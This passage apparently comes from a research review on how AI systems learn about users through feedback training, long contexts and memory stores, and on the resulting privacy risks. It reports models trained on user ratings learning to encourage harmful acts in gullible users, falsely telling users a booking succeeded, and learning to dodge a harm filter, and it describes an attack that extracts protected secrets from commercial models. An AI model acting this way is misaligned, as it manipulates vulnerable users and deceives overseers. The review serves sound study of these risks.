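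These results concern knowledge of users as a group. When millions of people choose, one person's taste has almost no effect on the outcome. But if an operator trained a separate adapter on each person's choices, the same mathematics would apply to that person's taste.

### Learning which users to treat differently

A model can earn more approval if it can tell from a conversation what kind of person the user is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rated good advice highly, but a few gullible or dependent ones preferred encouragement.

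Even when only 2% of the users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It relied on clues in the text about the user's character, and the effect did not require a description calling the user gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original model.

Resetting the model after every conversation would not prevent this behaviour, because the model has learned about a type of user and needs only the current conversation to recognise one. The experiment therefore shows that the model has knowledge of users in general, which it applies to individuals it has not encountered before.

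The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding conventional safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking, which is harder to detect.

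Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, which is Kumar and Garrabrant's concern, but it cannot target individual annotators. The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would give similar ratings.

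### Incentives that reach beyond the episode

A system could also gain by changing its users now so that they are easier to satisfy later. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it narrows its readers' interests. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Rewarding a system only for its current episode, as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for oracles, is meant to remove the incentive to cause such changes.

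To test this, Krueger and colleagues designed a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The training rewards the learner only for the current round, so it should learn to defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for more reward in the next round.

Learners trained by a simple method almost always defected, but many learned to cooperate under *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that cooperated in the last round scores higher in this one, so selection tends to copy it, even though its own training never rewards it for results in later rounds. Cooperation can also emerge without selection. Under Q-learning, another standard method, three of five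 learners cooperated 80 to 90% of the time because their past and present moves tended to match.

The attempted remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This lowered cooperation to close to the level of the simple method, although it still reached 20% in some runs with few learners.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in which types of reader stayed. The simulation modelled types of reader rather than individuals, so it too concerns users in general. It also shows a limit of resets, since wiping a solver's memory does not undo its effects on the people who will write the next queries.

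### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An operator might try to break the loop by training the next model only on harmless text that the last one wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that such text can still pass on a model's traits, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining answers, after which it is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

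The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, the easiest adjustment to its weights can also give it the preference. This works best if both models have the same internal structure, because the same adjustment then has the same side effects.

The transfer often fails. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and that it was weak when the adapter's rank was too low or too high. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for some animals, such as raccoons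 and frogs, did not transfer. Researchers also could not induce these preferences by adjusting the model's internal activity directly.

Transfer between different models is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a student's preference rose above that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student started as the same small model, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and their training data came in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of under one point. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions made a student better at counting letters, but a student from a different model family did not improve.

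Some of the reported failures may not hold for every model. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Their small models also acquired 40 to 92% of the effect when the teacher's lists were replaced with numbers drawn at random in the same overall proportions, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. So neither shuffling the numbers nor training all the weights reliably prevents transfer.

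Successive versions of a commercial model may share the same base, and traits transfer most easily between models that do. A tendency to flatter users could therefore survive a filter that removes all flattering text. But these experiments transferred preferences and skills, not facts about a person, so they do not show that knowledge of an individual can spread this way. The researchers also created most of the traits deliberately, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that traits that arise naturally may behave differently.

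### Real users over many model versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole loop on real users. It describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. For each version, Meta drew on users' conversations, paid annotators' rankings and signals such as whether a user kept chatting. Seven of those eight versions increased engagement in week-long comparisons with the version then in use.

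Small biases in this feedback could add up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot tended to be flattering, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups could learn to flatter. The researchers therefore used these signals only to help choose training examples. In a separate test, they removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the model was imitating the earlier conversations in its prompts. Keeping the model versions that do well in week-long tests resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, so it could favour models that change users' habits. Nie and colleagues did not test for this.

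*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on users' written replies instead of ratings, using real conversations from the WildChat collection. The method compares a model's original answer with the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's next message. This made models better at following instructions. But a reply such as "use shorter sentences, I'm dyslexic" contains a personal fact as well as a correction, and both can influence the update to the model.

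Meta's study followed real use over many versions, but it shows only that the models learned what users in general respond to. Meta filtered out identifying details before training, and the researchers measured engagement, not what the model knew about anyone. To find out whether knowledge of individuals builds up, researchers would need to train several successive versions with and without the same people's conversations. They could then ask each version about facts that can be inferred only by combining several conversations.

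## Experiments on what a model infers within one long conversation

A model can combine scattered details without retraining if they are all in the same context. The context keeps every message until the episode ends, so a reset at that point doesn't limit what the model learns about a user during the episode.

An episode can last for months. If someone sends a chatbot 20 messages a day, and each message and its reply together average 400 tokens, the conversation grows by 8,000 tokens a day. A million-token context window, like those of Anthropic's flagship models, could hold 125 days of that conversation, or about four months. At five messages a day, it would take 500 days to fill.

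### Inferring who the user is

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text. They gave models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, occupation, location and income. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. People can make such inferences too, according to the survey, so models mainly make them faster.

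Later results on chatbot conversations, rather than Reddit comments, vary widely. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) staged 240 conversations about mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played users whose profiles came from a US health survey, and was told to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes of the user. It found evidence for nine of them on average, and its first guess about these was right 76.5% of the time. It guessed mental health conditions in 234 conversations, with 94.9% accuracy, and occupations in 108, with 64.8% accuracy.

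*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that real conversations revealed much less about users' traits. It tested how well Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, could guess the traits of people in PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations with participants from 75 countries. The table gives Kimi's scores out of 100, which are roughly the percentage of correct guesses.

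| Attribute | GPT-5.4 on staged conversations, when it made a guess | Kimi K2.6 on real conversations | Always guessing the most common group in the real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 100% | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 86.7% | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 93.5% | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Education | 58.2% | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than the simple guess only on gender and on whether the user was a native or fluent speaker of English. Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. GPT-5.4 could skip an attribute when it saw no evidence, whereas Kimi had to choose. People also reveal more about themselves when they discuss their mental health than when they debate politics, and a model playing a user has that user's attributes in its instructions. GPT-5.4 found evidence for about nine attributes in real counselling transcripts too, so the staged users were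 not simply more talkative. Most PRISM conversations are also short, and *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) counted only 1,283 with five or more user messages.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. These histories cover many separate conversations, but they show what a model could infer if a single context held months of chat. They removed messages in which people stated their own age, gender, religion or similar traits, then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to infer each person's country, gender and age group.

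The model named the right country for 58.6% of people after reading the first 5% of each history. This rose to 75.1% after a quarter, 77.6% after half and 81.1% after the whole history. Age was harder to infer, and when the model did settle on the right age group, it typically needed 70% of the history. Some of the early guesses were stereotypes, as the model tended to attribute technical questions to men and fluent English to Americans. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

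Specific facts accumulate more steadily than these broad traits. In the unfiltered histories, 34.5% of messages contained personal information, and on average 52.2% of those messages came in the first half of a person's history. A model given twice as much of a history may infer little more about the person's nationality, but it will receive about twice as many details of their work, health and family. But length is only a rough guide to what a conversation reveals. In Wang and colleagues' staged conversations, which ran from 6 to 34 user turns, the number of turns explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes GPT-5.4 inferred.

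### Reading a model's internal estimate of the user

In these tests, researchers ask a model to guess, but a chatbot may form an estimate of its user without being asked. Researchers look for such an estimate in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts a trait from a weighted sum of these numbers.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a Llama 2 chat model to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training conversations came from language models playing users. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on similar conversations not used in training. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the estimates beside the chat.

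In a study with 19 people, a dashboard's estimates of users' age, gender and education became more accurate as the conversation went on, averaging 78% after six turns. This is weak evidence that the model was learning about individuals. All 19 participants had college degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored at least 82%. The estimates started at "unknown" in each conversation and may have improved only because they shifted to likely defaults.

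The probes' high scores on artificial conversations are also hard to interpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only short sequences of words or characters from the same conversations, without the model's activations. It scored 92 to 98%, about as well as the probes. The simulated users had instructions to reflect the trait being tested, so the trait was obvious from their words. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

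Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Chen and colleagues shifted them towards a group of users, the answers changed to suit that group for 93 to 100% of the test questions. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, a chatbot that had suggested direct flights to Hawaii said that there were none. The model can evidently act on an estimate of the user, even if the estimate it forms by itself is poor.

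A longer conversation can also make a model's estimate of its user worse. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) followed three small models through six rounds of scripted conversation. Some users gave no personal details but mentioned food or hobbies stereotypically associated with a group. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 classed 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Some stereotypes also overrode what users had said about themselves. Llama 3.1 kept stated traits well when the topics were neutral, but when the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, its probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

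When users who had given no details asked these models directly about their own traits, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. An operator therefore cannot find out what a model has inferred just by asking it. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Transluce, trained decoders to read a model's beliefs about its user from its activations, and these recovered the beliefs better than direct questions did. However, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) warns that the activation pattern that represents a concept such as factuality may shift during a long conversation, so a probe that works at the start may mislead later.

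### What harmless answers reveal about the context

Information can also leave the context before the operator erases it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then asked for ordinary things, such as a list of numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the replies. They could produce as much training data as they liked by giving the same commercial model secrets of their own.

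The attack recovered every two-digit secret in its test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus when each request built on the digits found so far, and 44% with fixed requests. For eight-digit secrets, it recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

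Fairoze and colleagues think the leak occurs mainly because the model avoids the number it is protecting. Suppose a model produces random two-digit numbers but never 47. If all the others are equally likely, then after 1,000 numbers there is less than a 1% chance that any other number is missing too, so the gap reveals the secret. Real models' outputs follow more complicated patterns, which is why the attack needs training. Consistent with this explanation, when the context held several numbers, the attack recovered only the protected one. For Opus, the share of digits recovered also rose with more forceful instructions, from 5% with a brief instruction to 64% with a long, emphatic one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this pattern came mostly from the difference between the two resistant models and the rest.

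The attacker has to know which model is in use and how long the secret is. Open-ended requests and conversations of several turns leaked almost nothing, so the results for numbers are weak evidence about ordinary chat. In a test closer to ordinary use, a trained attacker tried to tell from a routine message whether Opus had particular memories about a user, such as a health condition, in its context when it wrote the message. With false alarms held to 2.4%, the attacker detected 14% of the memories that were present, and a model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. This test covered one user's profile.

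A reader may be able to infer a sensitive fact from an assistant's replies without using statistics. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants answer routine messages about hotels, meals and travel with a sensitive fact about the user in the context. A reply that asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast never mentions diabetes, but a travel coordinator could guess it. They gave the replies to another model, allowed it three guesses at the fact, and subtracted its success rate when the fact was absent.

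When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the fact in under 1% of cases, counting five replies to each message. The other model could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, compared with 40.8%, 26.1% and 19.4% without the instruction. Across all five models tested, the instruction lowered the share of replies that met the user's needs by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Emphatic instructions backfired for Opus, but this one helped, perhaps because it asked for general discretion and did not name a value to avoid. Fairoze and colleagues expect such a general instruction to leave their attack nothing to read.

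### When an episode has no clear end

Two techniques let a conversation continue after its original text is gone. One is *compaction*, in which Anthropic's app replaces a long conversation with a summary. A 2,000-token summary takes up only 0.2% of a million-token context, so the person who sends 20 messages a day would need about three summaries a year and could continue the episode indefinitely.

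A useful summary is likely to keep the user's job, family and health problems, but it can also present guesses as facts. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a pilot test in which models kept a running record of two invented users. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started with three facts and had recorded more than 120 inferred attributes by the eighth round. The instructions told the models to retain earlier attributes, so growth was expected. But no model withdrew an inference in response to the user contradicting it. GPT-5.5 still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after one user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun.

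An operator could say that each summary starts a new episode. The summary would then be persistent state, and its size would count towards the limit of *b* bits on what the solver carries over.

The other technique is *test-time training*, in which a model updates some of its weights by taking small training steps on the text as it reads. The changed weights store information that an ordinary model would keep in its KV cache. The cache grows with every token, but the weights stay the same size, so the model can keep reading without running out of memory. To reset the model, the operator has to restore the original weights as well as discard the text. Otherwise, one user's conversation can affect the next user's answers. Checking what the model has kept is also harder than with a summary, because a person can't read the weights.

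### Limiting what an episode can collect

An operator who cannot rely on episodes ending by themselves can restrict what goes into each one.

| Limit | What it keeps from the solver | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns | Details that would come up later | Users have to start again and repeat themselves |
| Cap on tokens | Later details and long pasted documents | Large documents and projects no longer fit |
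| One task per episode | Connections between unrelated tasks | Someone has to decide where a task ends |
| Removing personal details first | Names and stated traits | Answers that depend on those details get worse |

None of the studies above capped the length of live conversations and measured the effect. Zaman and Garimella's experiment comes closest, because it restricted how much of each history the model read. Stopping halfway would have withheld nearly half of the messages containing personal information, but it lowered accuracy at inferring country only from 81.1% to 77.6%. A cap is therefore better at protecting specific facts than broad traits. People who knew about a cap might also put more into each message, which would make the cap less effective.

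A tight cap on turns would interrupt many requests. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* followed 187 conversations from commercial use in which the user wrote at least five messages. Typically, the first two messages contained 42.9% of the distinct content words the user eventually used, and the first five contained 86.8%. With a cap of two turns, users would have to plan their requests in advance or explain them again in a new episode.

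Removing personal details thoroughly means losing a lot of content, since about a third of the messages in Zaman and Garimella's collection contained some. Models can also still infer personal traits from the text that remains. Zaman and Garimella's model inferred most people's countries from messages that had passed a filter for stated traits, and Staab and colleagues had found in 2023 that anonymizing text did not stop models from inferring personal attributes. *CAMP* (2026) proposes masking details according to the risk that has built up over a conversation, since facts that are harmless separately may identify someone together. This could leave low-risk details in place, but the masking program itself has to keep track of what the user has revealed.

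Giving each task its own episode may reduce the system's usefulness the least. The person who asks for help with a job application, a blood test and directions to a clinic would use three episodes, and no single context would contain all three facts. The answers might also improve, because *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that a model's accuracy fell when the user's intent kept changing, but not when turns were added and the request stayed the same. Separate episodes work badly for tasks that depend on one another, such as planning meals around the results of the blood test. The user would have to copy the relevant results into the new episode, but could leave out the rest.

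## Experiments on memory stores that persist between sessions

Giving each task its own episode keeps facts from different tasks apart, but a memory store carries facts between episodes and can bring them back together. A stateless model with a memory store can therefore build up as full a picture of a user as it would in a single endless conversation.

### How a memory store works

A program around the model does the remembering, usually in four steps:

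1. During or after a conversation, a language model picks out facts about the user and saves them as short notes.
2. The program merges new notes with old ones. It may replace an outdated address, link related notes or summarise several of them in one.
3. When a new request arrives, the program searches for relevant notes. It typically converts the request and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's.
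4. The program places these notes in the context along with the user's message.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT extracts notes at each turn of a conversation, while Claude does so at the end of each session. Many current assistants place all the notes in every new context instead of searching them.

The store's size counts towards the limit of b bits on what a solver carries over. A thousand notes of 100 characters each take up about 800,000 bits, far more than is needed to identify someone. The same notes come to roughly 25,000 tokens, a fortieth of a million-token context window, so the program could supply all of them with every request. If the store kept every message word for word and supplied them all, the model would start each session with the same text as if the first conversation had never ended, and resetting it would achieve nothing.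 A search that returns only five notes limits what the model sees at one time, but different questions can retrieve different notes.

A persistent store also makes a system's safety harder to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, note that when an agent resets after each task, its designer can judge safety one episode at a time. Once notes persist, a harmless request may trigger a problem that began months earlier. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to controlling or deleting it.

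### Secrets that no single session contains

Suppose a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions its booking code, and in a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each session is harmless alone, but together they reveal when and where the user is going to counselling. The assistant might mention this when the user only wants help with a packing list.

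Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test called MemJoin in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* It has 288 artificial cases in which no single session reveals a secret but the full history does. To check each case, they gave the text to three language models. All three had to reject the secret when shown any one session alone, and at least two had to recover it from the full history.

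Six memory systems then read the sessions in order and wrote their own notes. For a later, ordinary task, each system supplied up to five notes to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. Yang and colleagues ran every case three times and counted a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

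| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Runs in which all three details reached the model | Disclosure rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from A-Mem | 13.9% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Notes from MemGPT | 11.1% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 9.4% | 64.8% | 14.1% |
| Notes from SimpleMem | 9.4% | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Notes from MemoryBank | 8.7% | 98.4% | 10.8% |
| Notes from LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
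| The full history | 22.9% | 100% | 22.9% |
| No history | 0% | 0% | – |

LangMem appears the most private, but mainly because its notes often left out one of the details. When all three details reached the model, it disclosed the secret about as often as it did with A-Mem. Mem0 and SimpleMem stored nearly all the details, but their searches missed some. Giving the model the entire store instead of five notes raised disclosure from 9.4% to 14.6% for Mem0 and to 17.7% for SimpleMem. Improving the search could therefore make the system less private.

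With every memory system, the model disclosed secrets in fewer cases than with the full history, but memory didn't always make disclosure less likely. With A-Mem's notes, the model disclosed secrets in 40 cases, including 15 where it had not disclosed them with the full history. Merging or linking notes may have made those secrets easier to state, although some of the difference could be chance variation between runs.

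The researchers also tested whether disclosure depended on the model linking notes about the same person. They replaced names and other identifiers that appeared in several notes with a different label in each place, so that "Mara" in two notes might become two unrelated people. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were still visible after the change. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the original sessions listed one by one. A privacy check limited to sensitive details would have found no difference between the two versions.

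These rates don't estimate how often real assistants reveal such secrets, because every case was designed to contain one. Another limitation is that language models judged the answers, without a systematic human check. But Yang and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, some both with and without written reasoning. Each of the six memory systems led to disclosures in every set-up, in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases.

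### The same questions with a growing store

An assistant's mistakes can increase over time even if its growing memory store isn't the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had assistants answer 1,867 emails from one Enron employee's mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. The total number of violations, such as leaks of private information, climbed steadily, even for an assistant with no memory. Over that period, Enron was heading towards collapse, and the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

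They therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the store. They built a store from the first 200 messages, asked a set of 40 questions without saving the answers, and repeated the test every 200 messages. They also asked each question without any memory. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved notes.

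The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two artificial series of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the artificial series, designs that searched widely and kept notes for a long time reached violation rates of about 30 to 50%. A design that favoured recent messages stayed roughly flat, often at 10 to 20%. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but followed the same pattern. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

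These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers chose questions that at least one design had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the answers also counted too many violations. In one sample, a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise all the rates equally and so cannot create the trend, but some kinds of error could become more common as a store fills up. In 26 cases, for instance, the model mistook a person's own record for someone else's.

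Summaries seemed to add to the risk. In one example, an assistant had read an email promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promising a colleague £25,000. It saved the summary "Severance payments of £15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. The summary contained no names, but either of the first two employees could have used it to work out what the other was getting.

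### Disclosure in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with all their notes about a user in the context share only the facts each recipient needs. A doctor, for example, needs to know about a patient's high blood pressure, but a financial adviser usually does not. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 recorded facts each, and asked models to write messages for them to landlords, employers, doctors and others. GPT-5 labelled which facts each message should include or leave out, and the researchers used only the labels that were the same under three simulated attitudes to privacy.

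After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts in a message where they did not belong. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6%. This rose to 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. For example, one model's message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

The measure counts a fact as leaked once it has appeared in any unsuitable message, so the total would grow with the number of messages even if the chance of a leak in each one stayed the same. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message would have a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages and an 87% chance in 200. The total also combines leaks to many recipients, none of whom necessarily learned much. Another test in the study gives better evidence that a larger store does harm. When the researchers kept the useful facts constant and added more private ones to the store, the share of facts leaked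 rose steadily.

Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced the leaks, but the model also left out more facts that the messages needed. Training may work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters reached about 26% on the same test after 48 tasks, and training it to judge what to share kept the figure below 5%. But an operator's training can also increase leaks. Goel and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to be helpful could bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

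PersistBench tests a different failure, in which notes about one part of a user's life distort an answer about another, even if nobody else sees that answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on 200 such cases was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 4%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the highest, 91%. Pulipaka and colleagues made the cases difficult on purpose, using a search program to find notes and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. When they swapped the notes between cases at random, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the models were reacting to particular notes and not just to having notes.

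A further 200 cases tested whether stored beliefs made models agree with the user when they should have been objective. The median failure rate was 97.8%, which fits Jain and Park's finding that memory profiles make models more sycophantic. *BenchPreS* reports that even leading models have trouble telling when a user's stored preferences don't belong in messages to third parties.

A model can use memory well without having a high leakage rate. In PersistBench, Claude Opus 4.5 misused notes in 18% of the cross-domain cases but failed to use a helpful note in only 2% of 100 other cases. GPT-4o had a lower leakage rate, 13%, but failed to use helpful notes in 53% of those other cases.

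### When several people share a store

A memory store that serves several people can reveal one person's information to another even when nobody is attacking it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant at a medical practice that has saved notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. A second patient with diabetes asks about medication. The search brings up the first patient's notes because they are about the same subject, and the assistant uses them in its reply. Each part of the memory system has worked as intended, but the search doesn't take into account whose notes they are.

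The same weakness can help someone who wants other people's data, because a question about a rare illness may retrieve the notes of the one patient who has it. A refusal can also leak information, since telling the questioner that they may not see a patient's record confirms that the person is a patient. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by returning the same "not found" result whether a record is missing or off limits.

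Some designs deliberately share experience between users. ShareMem, for example, reuses lessons from one person's tasks in another's. The severance summary shows how such a lesson can reveal the people it came from, especially if there were only a few. A lesson drawn from thousands of similar cases would carry less risk, but a memory store has no built-in guarantee like user-level differential privacy to limit each person's effect on it.

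Agents that work on a user's computer often keep their memory in ordinary text files, which they reread and which other people or agents may be able to open. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested such agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, with 20 everyday programming tasks. An agent would save a note on how to carry out a task, then follow the note in a later session and expose passwords that the researchers had planted.

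Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes that contained no secrets made this more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4, for instance, levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw. A larger store can therefore make an agent less careful even when the additions are harmless. No agent warned that its actions were unsafe. These tests involved passwords, and the rates might differ for medical or family details.

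### Separate stores and access checks

Giving each user a separate store is the simplest way to stop the search from returning someone else's notes, but an assistant that takes part in group conversations needs something more flexible. If Alice and Bob discuss a trip with the assistant's owner, Bob should be able to ask about the trip later without seeing what Alice told the assistant in private.

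Liu's rule handles this by labelling every note with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The program places a note in the context only if everyone in the current conversation is named on its label. If the program cannot tell who is present, it uses only public notes. A merged note is open only to people who were allowed to see all of its sources, so the third employee would have received the severance summary only if both original emails had been open to that employee. The check has to come before the model reads the notes, because a filter on the answer cannot undo what the model has already read.

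Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested the rule on 10,000 artificial histories. None of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden note, whereas a search without access checks put forbidden notes in 82% of its contexts. This result follows from the design, so it confirms that the program worked more than it tests the idea. The effect on usefulness was less predictable:

| Method | Needed notes that appeared in the top five |
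|---|---|
| Access check before the search ranks the notes | 97.2% |
| Separate store for each session | 74.0% |
| No access check | 67.4% |

The search without checks did worst because notes about other people took up places in the top five. The rule improved both privacy and usefulness, at least in conversations with many similar facts about different people. But the rule depends on the program identifying people correctly. If it mistakes one Bob for another, it will show him the wrong notes.

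Neither remedy stops an assistant from accumulating knowledge of one user. Liu's rule allows every current note into the context when the owner is alone with the assistant, even if the owner asks it to write a message to a landlord, because the landlord is not in the conversation. Access checks would therefore not have prevented the disclosures in MemJoin, where all the notes could legitimately have come from one user's sessions.

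### Filters on notes and answers

An operator could instead check each note before saving it and reject anything sensitive. This would stop a note such as "has diabetes", but MemJoin shows why it fails for facts that can be inferred by combining notes from several sessions. When the user mentions a booking code, the assistant may not yet have seen the directory entry that explains it. To catch such facts, the filter would have to reject nearly every date, place and code, or compare each new note with everything already in the store, which would build up the picture of the user that the filter was meant to prevent.

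Yang and colleagues tried several remedies at later stages. With A-Mem, they had the following effects:

| Remedy | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking personal details in notes | 0% | 5.2% |
| Removing clues that connect notes | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Supplying one note instead of up to five | 0% | 13.2% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% |

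Masking made the assistant almost useless. Removing connecting clues made the model refuse twice as many requests and become less helpful on tasks that depended on the notes. Supplying only one note protected the secrets because working out each secret required several, though someone could still collect the pieces by asking a series of questions.

The table overstates the benefit of filtering the answer, which appears to be the best option. Some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, so deleting those details raised the score. The filter also received information about what each task allowed, which a real product would have to infer. Filtering protects only the recipient, because the model has already combined the notes by then, so it doesn't serve Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose of keeping the solver ignorant.

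Stricter searches involve a similar trade-off. In PersistBench, requiring notes to be much closer in meaning to the question cut cross-domain failures from 50% to 0%, but raised the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful note from 20% to 97%. When a second language model chose the notes, cross-domain failures fell only to 31%, but missed helpful notes rose only from 19% to 27%.

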